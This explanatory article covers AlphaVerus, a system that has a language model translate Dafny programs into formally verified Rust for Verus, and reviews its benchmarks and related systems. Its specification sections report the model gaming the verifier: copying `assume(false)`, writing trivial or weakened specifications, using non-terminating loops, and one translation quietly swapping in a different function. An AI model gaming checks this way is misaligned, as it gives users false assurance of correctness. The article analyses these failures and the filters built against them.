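# AlphaVerus: generating formally verified Rust code by translating from Dafny

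## Verified Rust code and how AlphaVerus produces it

AlphaVerus uses a large language model to write programs together with mathematical proofs that they are correct. Pranjal Aggarwal, Bryan Parno and Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University described it in the preprint *AlphaVerus* in December 2024, and the conference version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. The programs are in Rust, a popular language for operating systems and other low-level software, and a tool called Verus checks the proofs. Very little proved Rust code existed for a model to imitate, so AlphaVerus makes its own examples. It translates programs from an older language, Dafny, repairs the translations using Verus's error messages, and adds the successful translations to the model's later prompts.

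This kind of checking is called formal verification. Ordinary testing checks a program's results on a selection of inputs, whereas formal verification treats the program as a mathematical object and proves a statement about every input it accepts. The practice is rare because it takes so much labour. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) estimates that verifying a program takes upwards of ten times the human labour of writing it in many cases. As a reason to verify software anyway, the paper cites a security flaw in the Bash shell, a standard component of Unix, that went undiscovered for 25 years.

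### The parts of a verified program

A verified program has three components. The specification is a formal statement of which inputs a function accepts (its preconditions) and what its output must satisfy (its postconditions). The implementation is the ordinary code that runs. The proof annotations are extra lines that help the verifier establish that the implementation meets the specification. All three appear in a short function that AlphaVerus completed, which decides whether a number is prime (the comments after the double slashes are explanatory additions):

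```rust
fn is_prime(num: u32) -> (result: bool)
    requires num >= 2,                 // precondition: 0 and 1 are excluded
    ensures result <==> spec_prime(num as int),   // postcondition
{
    let mut i = 2;                     // the next divisor to try
    let mut result = true;
    while i < num
        invariant                      // proof annotations: two facts about the loop
            2 <= i <= num,
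            result <==> spec_prime_helper(num as int, i as int),  // key fact
    {
        if num % i == 0 {              // true when i divides num exactly
            result = false;
        }
        i += 1;
    }
    result
}
```

The postcondition uses two definitions from earlier in the file. `spec_prime_helper(num, limit)` is true when no whole number from 2 to `limit - 1` divides `num`. `spec_prime(num)` sets the limit to `num`, which gives the usual definition of a prime. The symbol `<==>` means "exactly when", so the function must return true for every prime and false for every other number it accepts.

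*Verus* (Lattuada, Hance and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool of the same name that lets programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust-like syntax beside the code. Parno is one of its developers. Verus turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver (a type of automated theorem prover). SMT solvers handle simple arithmetic and logic without help, but they usually cannot complete a proof by induction on their own. Loops require such proofs because the number of iterations is not known in advance.

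A loop invariant is a statement that holds before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. *Loops and invariants*, a chapter of the Verus guide, gives three conditions that an invariant must meet, and the invariant in `is_prime` meets all three. On entry, `i` is 2, so there are no divisors from 2 up to but not including `i` to test, and `result` is correctly true. Each pass tests one more divisor and then raises `i` by one, so `result` remains correct for all divisors below the new `i`. The loop stops when `i < num` is false. The first line of the invariant keeps `i` from exceeding `num`, so the two must then be equal, which makes the second line of the invariant the same as the postcondition.

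This argument doesn't depend on the value of `num`, so it covers all 4,294,967,294 values that the precondition allows. A faulty version that tries only the divisors 2, 3, 5 and 7 below `num` gives the right answer for every number up to 120 and first fails at 121, which is 11 times 11. Tests confined to smaller numbers would not reveal the error, but Verus would reject the code because no valid invariant for its loop would be enough to prove the postcondition.

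The phrase "all inputs" needs two qualifications. First, Verus permits executable code that never finishes, so acceptance means only that any answer the function returns meets the specification. By default, current versions require a `decreases` clause on each loop, which gives a quantity that shrinks with every pass. Verus' *Lightweight termination checking* describes this as a lint, a check for likely mistakes that falls short of a full guarantee. The 2024 listing has no such clause, although `num - i` would work. The second and larger qualification is that Verus checks code against the specification but cannot check whether the specification matches what its author wanted.

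Verus also verifies one function at a time. In the same listing, the model then writes `largest_prime_factor`, which calls `is_prime`. When Verus checks `largest_prime_factor`, it uses only the postcondition of `is_prime`, not its code. Verus deletes the specifications and proof annotations before compilation, so they add no runtime overhead.

### The shortage of examples and the detour through Dafny

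Language models learn to write in a language from large numbers of examples, and Rust has millions. For Verus, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck counted fewer than ten public repositories in late 2024. More Verus code has been published since, and by April 2026 the Verus publications page listed 22 papers by users of the tool, 14 with links to code. That is still a small amount of code, and much of it is in large, specialised systems such as operating-system kernels.

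Dafny, which K. R. M. Leino introduced in 2010, had a longer history and a larger stock of verified programs. It is a programming language with a built-in verifier. According to its tutorial, the programmer states what the code should do, and the tool proves that the code matches. Loughridge and colleagues had gathered 782 verified Dafny programs into a benchmark called DafnyBench. Of these, 556 came from GitHub, 62 from a set of textbook programs called Clover, and 164 from a set of Python exercises that an earlier project had translated into Dafny with GPT-4. The GitHub search began with about 15,000 files. Roughly two thirds were duplicates, and many of the rest failed to verify or lacked postconditions or proof annotations.

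Aggarwal and colleagues dropped the programs that Dafny could verify with no proof annotations at all, since these would teach a model little about proving. That left 562. (They removed 220 programs, against the 208 that Loughridge and colleagues had counted as needing no annotations.)

Dafny and Verus have similar syntax, but their data types, language features and underlying verifiers differ too much for a script to convert one to the other. Verus also requires proofs that the Dafny original didn't need, mainly that arithmetic doesn't overflow. Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large, while Rust's have a fixed number of bits, so Verus rejects an addition or multiplication in executable code unless it can prove that the result fits.

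Verus' *Preconditions (requires clauses)* illustrates the burden with a function that multiplies a number by 8 by doubling it three times. With 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, Verus rejects the function until the programmer adds a precondition limiting the input to between −16 and 15. The difficulty remains even though the tool has matured. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) built the same small data structure in both systems and needed to divide by 64 and round up. In Lean, where numbers are unbounded, `(d + 63) / 64` was enough. In Verus, the addition could overflow for very large `d`, so Crichton had to use a longer formula.

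In one of AlphaVerus's translations, the Dafny source searches part of a sequence for the last occurrence of a value, with no limit on the sequence's length. The Rust version adds preconditions that the searched part has fewer than 100,000 elements and that its end index fits in a signed 32-bit integer. The Rust proof is sound, but it covers fewer inputs than the Dafny proof.

### Exploration

AlphaVerus works in rounds, each beginning with a stage called exploration. The model is Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contains a Dafny program, a file describing Verus syntax, some worked examples (exemplars), and instructions to convert the program without changing its specification or invariants. The first round uses five exemplars from Verus's own repository.

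The model then produces 256 candidate translations of each program, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. One pass over the 562 programs yields 143,872 candidates, and Verus checks them all. Those that verify go to the critique stage, which filters out translations with trivial or unfaithful specifications. If none of a program's candidates verifies, AlphaVerus keeps those with valid syntax and tries to repair them. Earlier methods for bootstrapping a model from its own output generally kept only correct solutions, but here a failed translation can still be useful because Verus reports what is wrong with it and where.

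### Treefinement

The repair stage is a search that Aggarwal and colleagues named Treefinement. The model is shown a broken program and its error messages, asked for a corrected version, and the process repeats. Treefinement follows many of these chains of corrections at once and puts more effort into the promising ones, because a single chain can go wrong early and never recover.

The search forms a tree in which each node is a complete program with the errors Verus reported for it, and each edge is one attempted repair. For each repair, AlphaVerus gives the model a node's program and error messages, plus examples of earlier broken programs with their errors and corrected versions. The prompt has the model write down its reasoning about the errors before rewriting the whole program. It forbids changes to the specification, except that the model may add a reasonable limit on input size to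 deal with overflow. The prompt gives an array length below 10 as an example of an unreasonable limit. AlphaVerus makes 32 repairs at each level of the tree and goes at most 8 levels deep, so a search can try up to 256 repairs. It stops as soon as one of them verifies.

To decide which nodes deserve more repairs, AlphaVerus computes a score from the verifier's output:

score = (verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) ÷ (verified functions + unverified functions)

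A program whose functions all verify without warnings scores 1. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores (2 − 0.1) ÷ 3, or 0.63. A program with one verified function, two unverified functions and three errors scores (1 − 0.3) ÷ 3, or 0.23.

The score is a rough measure of how far an attempt is from a working program. For a program with a single function, the first term stays at zero until the attempt succeeds, so only the counts of errors and warnings distinguish failed attempts. Those counts can mislead, because one missing invariant may cause several errors that a single added line would fix, while a lone error may come from a wrong algorithm. The score's advantage is that it is available from every run of Verus, without training a second model as a judge.

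The scores feed into a search method called REBASE, short for "reward balanced search", which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, developed for mathematics problems. Welleck is an author of that paper too. REBASE shares out a fixed budget of new attempts among all the nodes at the current level, using a formula known as a softmax:

share of a node = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all nodes at that level)

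T, the temperature, controls how strongly the search favours high scores. AlphaVerus sets it to 0.1. If A and B are the only nodes at their level, dividing the 0.4 gap between their scores by T gives 4, so A's weight is e⁴, or about 55, times B's. Of 32 repairs, A's share is 31.4 and B's is 0.6. Wu and colleagues round such figures to whole numbers, which gives A 31 repairs and B one. At a temperature of 1 the split would be 19 to 13, and at very high temperatures it would approach 16 each. Aggarwal and colleagues describe their version as sampling nodes from this distribution, so the actual numbers would vary a little between runs.

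At a temperature of 0.1, a node that is clearly ahead therefore gets nearly all of the budget. In practice, a level holds up to 32 programs, many with similar scores, and those split the budget fairly evenly. Aggarwal and colleagues did not tune the temperature. They had some reason to expect REBASE to work, since in Wu and colleagues' tests a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 46.8% of a set of competition problems with 32 REBASE samples and 45.5% with 256 independent samples.

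AlphaVerus differs from the original REBASE in that each node is a whole program. In mathematics, each node is one step of a solution, and the search adds the next step to the end. This works when the earlier steps are sound, but it suits program repair badly because the place where Verus reports an error is often some distance from the place that needs changing. In the doubling example, Verus flags the line that adds a number to itself, but the fix is a precondition at the top of the function. Similarly, Verus checks a loop separately from the function around it, so an error inside the loop may disappear only when the programmer copies one of the function's preconditions into the invariant. Treefinement can make both changes because every repair rewrites the whole program, while a search that could only append lines could make neither.

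### From successes to exemplars

When a repaired translation verifies, it joins the others in the critique stage. AlphaVerus adds the translations that pass to a pool, each paired with its Dafny source, and uses them as examples for exploration in the next round.

AlphaVerus builds a second pool of examples from the failed versions that led to each verified program. It pairs each failed version and its error messages with the final program, so a program that verified after four failed versions yields four repair examples. Each example goes directly from a broken program to the working one and skips the intermediate attempts, some of which may not have brought the program closer to verifying.

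Before each call to the model, AlphaVerus randomly selects examples from the relevant pool and places them in the prompt. The model's weights never change, so any improvement between rounds comes from better examples. If AlphaVerus fails to translate a program in one round, it makes another 256 attempts in the next, with different examples in the prompt. Aggarwal and colleagues inspected the output manually and report that AlphaVerus handled basic syntax in the early rounds, then simple number theory, and later programs with mutable arrays and sets. By the end, the pools held 247 translated programs and 102 repair paths. Together with 579 examples of exploited specifications from the critique stage, these make up the Dafny2Verus collection.

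AlphaVerus uses translation only to build this collection. Its purpose is verified code generation, in which a person supplies a specification and the model must write both the code and the proof annotations. The procedure is nearly the same as for translation, but without the Dafny source. The model receives translated programs from the collection as examples and generates a batch of candidates. If one verifies, the task is done. Otherwise, the candidates go to Treefinement along with the stored repair examples. The model generated `is_prime` this way. It received the definitions, the function's first line, the precondition and the postcondition, and wrote everything between the outer braces, including the two lines of the invariant.

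## Benchmark experiments: how often the generated code passed the verifier

Aggarwal and colleagues tested AlphaVerus on verified code generation with two sets of human-written specifications, both derived from popular collections of short Python exercises. The first, HumanEval-Verus, is an open-source project whose contributors rewrite HumanEval exercises by hand as verified Rust. On 4 November 2024 it held 49 programs, which Aggarwal and colleagues split into 85 functions so that the model could attempt each one separately. The second is a verified version of MBPP with 78 programs, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) translated from Dafny in *AutoVerus*. They started with 153 Dafny versions of MBPP exercises and excluded 67 that verify with no proof annotations and 8 that depend on features Verus handles poorly, such as strings and floating-point numbers.

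The score is pass@256, the share of tasks for which at least one of 256 generated programs passes the verifier. A model can score well even if most of its programs fail. This matters less for verified code, because Verus identifies a program that passes and nobody has to read the others.

### Main results

The models in the first two rows of the table were given only a few worked examples. The other rows use Llama 3.1 70B with examples from the Dafny2Verus collection.

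| Method | HumanEval-Verus | Functions solved (of 85) | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, few examples | 11.8% | 10 | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o, few examples | 27.1% | 23 | 35.9% |
| AlphaVerus, exploration only | 27.1% | 23 | 59.1% |
| Exploration, then 256 single repairs | 29.4% | 25 | 61.5% |
| Exploration, then 32 chains of 8 repairs | 29.4% | 25 | 62.8% |
| Exploration, then best-first search | 28.2% | 24 | 61.5% |
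| Exploration, then Treefinement | 32.9% | 28 | 65.7% |

The exemplars account for most of the improvement. They took Llama from 10 functions to 23 on HumanEval-Verus, level with GPT-4o, and more than doubled its score on MBPP. Treefinement then added five functions and about six and a half percentage points. (The last MBPP figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of programs: 51 of 78 would be 65.4% and 52 would be 66.7%.)

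Aggarwal and colleagues call AlphaVerus the first method with a non-zero score on a verified version of HumanEval. Their own baselines, which used ordinary prompting, solved 10 and 23 of the benchmark's functions, so the claim can hold only for systems built for the task. They tried to adapt one such system, AutoVerus, but could not get worthwhile results and left it out of the table.

Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, reached a success rate similar to AlphaVerus's with a different model and far fewer attempts. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the specifications of 55 HumanEval-Verus programs. Over five runs, with up to five rounds of correction in each, it produced verified code for 20 of them, or 36%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Shefer and colleagues scored whole programs, which is generally harder than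 completing one function at a time. Still, the result suggests that a better model can succeed with much less search.

### How much the search contributed

Treefinement had more attempts than exploration alone, because it could make up to 256 repairs in addition to the 256 initial candidates. To see whether the extra attempts explained the gain, Aggarwal and colleagues plotted the share of HumanEval-Verus functions solved against the total number of programs generated. Exploration levelled off, while Treefinement kept solving more. So the repairs solved some functions that further sampling probably would not have.

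The evidence that tree search works better than linear repair is weaker. Both kinds of linear repair solved 25 of the 85 functions, and Treefinement solved 28. Because every method faced the same functions, only those that one method solved and the other missed help to compare them. In the best case for Treefinement, it solved everything that linear repair solved, plus three more. If the two methods were equally good, all three differences would favour the same method one time in four by chance. MBPP adds a gap of about two programs in the same direction. Even if every difference on both sets favoured Treefinement, there would be only five, and all five would favour the same method by chance one time in 16.

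Caution is also needed because the 85 functions come from only 49 programs, so some are closely related, and because Aggarwal and colleagues report a single figure for each method, with no measure of variation between runs. Best-first search, a tree search that always works on the highest-scoring program, solved one function fewer than linear repair. REBASE's advantage, if it is real, therefore comes from how it spreads its attempts over several programs.

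With 32 attempts per function, HumanEval-Verus scores kept rising as AlphaVerus collected more exemplars over successive translation rounds, but with 256 attempts they levelled off. Later exemplars seem to have helped the model succeed more often without greatly extending the range of functions it could solve at all.

### The same exemplars with other models

Because the exemplars go into the prompt, any model can use them. Aggarwal and colleagues gave the collection that Llama 3.1 70B had built to three other models and measured the change on HumanEval-Verus:

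| Model | Few examples | With the Dafny2Verus collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen-32B | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 37.7% |

GPT-4o's code passed the verifier on 37.7% of HumanEval-Verus, about 32 functions. This is the paper's best result on that benchmark, ahead of the 70B model with Treefinement, and is evidence that a weaker model's successful translations can help a stronger one.

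With only a few examples, the 8B and 70B Llama models each solved 10 functions. With the collection, the 8B model solved 16 and the 70B model solved 23 before any repair. Unfamiliarity with Verus may have held both models back, so that the larger model's greater ability helped only after it had seen enough of the language. The errors that Shefer and colleagues recorded fit this explanation. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet added proofs to existing Verus programs, the verifier reported 192 type errors, such as an ordinary Rust integer where Verus expects an unbounded one, and only 46 failed assertions. In Dafny, the most common errors were failures to prove an invariant or postcondition.

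A smaller model can also be the cheaper choice. At the prices Aggarwal and colleagues used, one output from the 70B model cost as much as eight from the 8B model. The 8B model reached 55% for 128 cost units, and the 70B model needed about four times as much to match it. These figures must be for MBPP, since no HumanEval-Verus score came near 55%. With a large enough budget, the 70B model scored higher.

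### Overlap between the exemplars and the tests

A prompt containing the answer to a test question, or something close to it, would inflate the scores. Aggarwal and colleagues found considerable overlap between DafnyBench, the source of their translations, and both test sets. The overlap with MBPP arises because the translated Python exercises in DafnyBench come from the same project whose Dafny programs Yang and colleagues turned into test tasks. So many of the 78 tasks probably had a counterpart in the material that AlphaVerus translated.

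To deal with this, Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the exemplars with each test program four times, looking for any that were the same or at least 50% similar. If GPT-4 reported a match more than twice, they left that exemplar out of the prompt whenever the model attempted that program. In their manual checks, this worked much better than the usual search for shared runs of words, which can miss a match when two versions of an exercise use different variable names.

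AlphaVerus doesn't report how many exemplars the check removed or how many matches it missed. This omission matters more for MBPP, because the exemplars and the benchmark directly share an origin, and the exemplars raised Llama's score by 32 percentage points, against 15 on HumanEval-Verus. Even without duplicates, the exemplars would include exercises of the same type as MBPP's, with specifications in a similar style. That advantage is legitimate, but it makes HumanEval-Verus the better guide to performance on unfamiliar problems.

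### Whether a pass meant a valid proof

Verus has statements that switch off part of its checking. The best known is `assume(false)`, which makes Verus treat a falsehood as true. Anything follows from a falsehood, so any program with this statement in the right place will pass. Programmers use it when debugging unfinished proofs. During translation, AlphaVerus searches for such statements and discards programs that contain them.

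Aggarwal and colleagues describe no such check for the benchmarks. They count a task as solved if Verus accepts any of the candidates. The guide to their released code lists filtering as a step in building the collection, but lists only exploration and Treefinement for solving new tasks. The extras for the solving stage include a file named `critic_model.py`, but the instructions don't call for running it. The published scores therefore appear to measure only whether Verus accepted the code.

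Other groups considered a check necessary. Yang and colleagues wrote a tool called Lynette that rejects a candidate if the model has changed the code or specification it was given, or has added a statement like `assume`. In their main experiment, Lynette rejected 326 of 2,637 candidates, or 12.4%. Shefer and colleagues also found models deleting definitions or simplifying specifications, and added a validation step to catch these changes. Lynette's rejection rate doesn't carry over directly to AlphaVerus, because AlphaVerus's exemplars had already passed a filter and its task leaves the model free to write its own code. But given these findings, it isn't safe to assume that there were no invalid passes.

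Aggarwal and colleagues present one program in the AlphaVerus preprint as having passed the verifier, but its proof contains a false assertion. The function `unique_sorted` removes duplicates from a sorted list, and the model's Rust code does this correctly. The proof annotations then assert that the result is as long as the original list. For a list containing 1 twice, the result has one element, so the assertion is false and Verus should reject the program. The loop invariant also doesn't state that the result is in increasing order, which the postcondition requires. Either the printed version differs from the one the researchers tested, or the program passed without a valid proof.

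### Adding proofs to existing code: AutoVerus and SAFE

AutoVerus and SAFE, two other systems for Verus that appeared shortly before AlphaVerus, tackle the easier task of proof annotation, in which correct code already exists. On this task AlphaVerus solved 75.7% of the MBPP programs, ten percentage points more than when it had to write the code as well. Aggarwal and colleagues compared this with 65.4% for AutoVerus and 59.0% for SAFE, though neither comparison is on equal terms.

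AutoVerus relies on expert advice written into its prompts. It works in three phases modelled on how experienced Verus users write proofs:

1. The model proposes loop invariants for every loop, and AutoVerus ranks the results and merges the useful parts.
2. A series of specialised prompts corrects common omissions, such as an invariant that fails to state the length of an array.
3. If the proof still fails, AutoVerus picks one of the remaining errors and passes it to a prompt for that type of error. It repeats this until the proof passes or the budget runs out.

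AutoVerus also uses an established algorithm called Houdini, which deletes annotations that Verus cannot prove and keeps the rest. If the model's suggestions include a correct and sufficient proof, Houdini will find it without another call to the model.

Yang and colleagues designed AutoVerus around GPT-4o, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues ran it on a 70B model. With GPT-4o, AutoVerus proved 68 of the 78 MBPP programs, or 87%, which is well above AlphaVerus's score. Running both systems on a 70B model is a reasonable way to compare the methods, and AlphaVerus did better in that comparison, but this doesn't show that it was the better tool for someone with access to GPT-4o. AutoVerus also worked with limited time and few tries. It proved 81 of the 150 tasks in its full benchmark within 30 seconds each, and its MBPP result allowed at most three tries per task. However, it handles only single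 functions, so Aggarwal and colleagues could not run it on HumanEval-Verus.

SAFE changes the model itself. In *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite 45,395 small programs in the subset of Rust that Verus supports, and succeeded with 21,398. GPT-4o and then a smaller model wrote specifications for these. SAFE tested each specification on cases with known answers and kept it if it accepted at least 80% of the correct answers and rejected at least 60% of randomly altered ones. Imperfect specifications were acceptable because their purpose was to give the model practice in writing proofs.

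GPT-4o then ran for a month to produce the first thousand or so proofs. Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeekCoder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, on the successful ones, had it write more proofs, and repeated the process for three rounds. This gave 9,706 verified programs. Like AlphaVerus, SAFE learns from pairs of broken and working proofs.

The 59.0% is SAFE's published result with its intended model, from 10 initial proofs and up to 100 repairs. AlphaVerus's standard settings allow more than four times as many attempts, which favours it. This difference may not explain the whole gap, since Chen and colleagues found that further rounds of repair added less than one percentage point. AlphaVerus also started with far less material, 562 Dafny programs, and needed neither GPT-4o nor any training, but it relied on a large number of attempts on each problem.

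### Training on problems the system sets itself

Aggarwal and colleagues left training on their collection to future work. All three later joined a larger team that did this training. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the Dafny2Verus specifications and on thousands of new ones written by a language model. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and was accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

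The system has a solver, which writes code and proofs, and a proposer, which writes specifications. In each round the solver, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, makes 10 attempts at every specification, and Verus checks them. The team then trains the original model afresh on the verified solutions, using at most one per specification. The success rate also determines each specification's difficulty label: easy if at least 80% of attempts pass, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard if some pass but fewer than 20%, and impossible if none pass. The proposer is given 12 labelled examples and writes a new specification at a requested difficulty. Verus filters out malformed specifications, and the rest join the pool for the next round.

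Wilf and colleagues measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt verifies, and averaged it over five complete runs. In the following results, the models trained only on Dafny2Verus and its offshoots, with the two test sets held back:

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval-Verus |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus without Treefinement | 6.48% | 7.24% |
| Training on the original specifications only | 10.99% | 10.99% |
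| Propose, Solve, Verify | 25.25% | 16.18% |

The second row separates the effect of training from the effect of the new specifications. On MBPP, training on the original specifications raised the score by about 4.5 percentage points over prompting, and the new specifications added another 14. On HumanEval-Verus, the gains were about 4 and 5 points.

The first row doesn't represent the published AlphaVerus well, because it omits Treefinement and the paper doesn't name the model behind it. If it was the same 3-billion-parameter model that the team trained, the comparison fairly tests training against prompting at that size, but it is little evidence of how a 70B model with hundreds of attempts would compare. The gap also narrows with more attempts. At pass@10 on HumanEval-Verus, the trained model scored 23.1% and the AlphaVerus baseline 18.0%.

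In another experiment, Wilf and colleagues tested how much the verifier mattered by training on all of the solver's output without checking whether it passed. Pass@1 fell to 11.31% on MBPP and 7.75% on HumanEval-Verus, roughly half of what the full system achieved and no better than training on the original specifications alone. Removing the difficulty labels had a much smaller effect, lowering the average score by 5.6%, perhaps because the proposer controlled difficulty only loosely. The solver passed 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

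Raising the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000 improved results on only one of the two test sets. Pass@1 rose from 21.8% to 32.0% on MBPP, but barely changed on HumanEval-Verus, going from 14.4% to 14.3%.

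## Inspecting the specifications: the filter and what it missed

In benchmark tasks, a person has already written the specification, but when AlphaVerus translates a Dafny program, the model writes the specification as well as the code. Verus checks the code only against that specification, so if the model writes a wrong postcondition and code that satisfies it, Verus accepts the program.

The search makes such errors more likely to survive. Exploration produces 256 candidates for each Dafny program, and weaker specifications are generally easier to prove. If 255 candidates state the postcondition faithfully and fail, while one leaves out half of it and verifies, the incomplete one goes forward. So AlphaVerus needs a way to judge specifications that doesn't depend on whether the code verifies, which the critique stage is meant to provide.

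### The critique stage

The stage has three parts, and AlphaVerus discards a translation that fails any of them. The simplest is the text search for `assume(false)` and similar statements, trivial preconditions, and `#[verifier::external]`, which makes Verus ignore a piece of code. Aggarwal and colleagues considered text matching sufficient because Verus has few such features.

The second part, the comparison model, is a language model that receives the Dafny source and the Verus translation. It is prompted to list the conditions in each program, compare them step by step, and give a verdict on whether they are the same. The prompt allows minor differences, including limits on input size that prevent overflow. For a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, it gives 47 as a reasonable limit and 5 as an unreasonable one. The 47th Fibonacci number is the largest that fits in an unsigned 32-bit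 integer. AlphaVerus samples 32 verdicts and discards the translation if enough are negative, though the preprint doesn't give the threshold.

The exploit model receives the translated specification without the Dafny source and tries to satisfy it with a trivial program, usually one to five lines that return a constant. If Verus accepts any of its 32 attempts, AlphaVerus treats the specification as flawed. One example in the prompt is a function that should compute a power of 2 but has the postcondition `result == result`, which is true of any result.

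Specifications for arrays can have less obvious flaws. Suppose a function should double every number in an array, and its postcondition requires each element of the result to be twice the element at the same position in the input. If the postcondition doesn't also require the two arrays to have the same length, the function can return an empty array and still satisfy it, because there are no elements to check. Aggarwal and colleagues give a missing length condition as an example of the subtler flaws that the exploit model can find. AlphaVerus adds each successful exploit to a pool of examples for the exploit model's later prompts.

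### Translation with and without the filter

To see whether the critique stage mattered, Aggarwal and colleagues removed it and ran the translation loop on 100 DafnyBench programs. AlphaVerus appeared to translate a large fraction of them, but mainly by using `assume(false)`. At first only one translation contained the statement, but it passed verification and so became an exemplar. The model then copied the statement into other translations, which became exemplars in turn. Soon every new translation used it, and the number of correct translations stopped growing.

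After the researchers dealt with that loophole, others appeared. The model wrote trivial specifications, left small gaps in others, and found a rarely used debugging feature that allows infinite loops, which meet any postcondition because they never return. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In AlphaVerus, the behaviour spread entirely through the prompts.

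The later loopholes are evidence that banning `assume(false)` would not have been enough. However, the experiment removed the whole stage at once, so it doesn't show how much the comparison model and the exploit model each contributed.

With the filter in place, AlphaVerus accepted 247 translations, equal to 44% of the source programs. The 579 exploit examples each pair a flawed specification with a trivial program that satisfies it. They outnumber the source programs, so some sources must have produced more than one. Translation evidently often produced weak specifications, and Verus alone would have accepted them.

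### A wrong specification among the published examples

The preprint's appendix prints three translations, and the specification of one of them is wrong. Its Dafny source defines a function R on the whole numbers:

R(0) = 0

R(n) = R(n − 1) − n if R(n − 1) is greater than n, and R(n − 1) + n otherwise

The Dafny program, `calcR`, promises to return R(n). The Verus version never mentions R and promises to return n(n + 1)/2, which is the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. Working out the first few values by hand shows that these are different functions:

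| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny: R(n) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Verus: n(n + 1)/2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

R and the formula agree up to n = 3. At n = 4 the previous value, 6, is greater than 4, so R subtracts 4 and gives 2, while the formula adds 4 and gives 10. They never agree again, because the formula always adds, so R stays at least 8 lower. On a 64-bit machine the Verus preconditions allow 100,000 values of n, and the translation matches its source on four of them.

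The Verus code keeps the original loop, but the loop only counts up to n. Its invariant is `true`, whereas the Dafny invariant was that the running total equals R(i). The code after the loop computes the formula directly. A faithful translation would have been harder to verify because it would have needed a recursive definition of R, an invariant connecting the loop to that definition, and a proof that the running total never overflows.

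The exploit model is badly suited to catching this error because the specification allows exactly one answer for each input, so no constant will satisfy it. A short program that computes the formula would satisfy it, and if the exploit model had written one, AlphaVerus would have discarded the translation. But AlphaVerus would have discarded a correct specification of the sum from 1 to n for the same reason.

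The comparison model should have caught the substitution, because both definitions were in its prompt and replacing one function with another isn't among the differences that the prompt allows. Sampling 32 verdicts helps against occasional errors, but not if the model misreads the program the same way each time. That risk is greater because AlphaVerus used the same Llama model to write the translation and to judge it.

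Aggarwal and colleagues point to the three printed programs as examples right after describing the translations that passed the critique stage, but they don't say whether `calcR` is one of the 247. The other two printed programs are better translations. One is the search function with added size limits, and the other, a proof about a counter that moves up or down by one, matches its source. Three programs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the authors chose them to show what AlphaVerus could do, so people evidently can overlook this kind of error too.

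### Outside checks on translated specifications

*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs Verus proofs using counterexamples, which are concrete values that make a proof step fail. When the group inspected the Dafny2Verus tasks for use as test material, they found that many had tautological preconditions and postconditions, meaning conditions that are true whatever the values. They asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each task's specification made the program trivial, and took a majority vote. This left 67 tasks. The paper doesn't give the starting number, but if it was all 247 translations, the filter kept 27%.

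An always-true precondition is harmless because it only allows every input. An always-true postcondition is a serious defect because any output satisfies it, and the exploit model should have caught it. Yang, Sun and colleagues don't say how many tasks had each kind, and they report no human check of the model's votes, so their audit is good evidence that bad specifications got through, but not of how many did.

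The 67 tasks that remained were also easy by 2026 standards. Given the code and specification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote working proofs for 64 of them by retrying with Verus's error messages. The same method worked on 20 of 68 HumanEval-Verus tasks.

A larger project suggests that the problem isn't limited to AlphaVerus. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They use "vericoding" to mean verified code generation. They drew on existing verification benchmarks, programming exercises and mathematical software documentation, and used language models to translate many of the specifications between languages. A language model also compared translations with their sources, much as in AlphaVerus.

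After further quality checks, 2,166 Verus tasks remained. Nine models each had five attempts on most tasks and received error messages after each failure. A separate check rejected solutions that used known ways of bypassing the verifier. Of the Verus tasks, 44% were solved by at least one model, compared with 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean. GPT-5, the best single model on Verus, solved 31%.

Bursuc and colleagues then read five randomly chosen solutions for each combination of language and source, at most 125 programs in total. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. Verus had many weak specifications, which they attributed to translation.

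Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. Solved tasks are still the right comparison for AlphaVerus, which also kept only programs that verified. The combined figure of about 24% can't be applied directly to AlphaVerus, because the models, sources and filters were different.

### What flawed exemplars could affect

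AlphaVerus puts translations from its collection into prompts, so a bad one can influence later output. An example with an empty postcondition doesn't show the model how to prove anything. It wastes space in the prompt and may encourage the kind of shortcut that spread through the unfiltered experiment. Aggarwal and colleagues did not test whether a cleaner collection would raise the benchmark scores. The risk grows when the specifications become training problems, as they did in Wilf and colleagues' later work, because a model can solve a problem with an empty postcondition without learning anything about proof.

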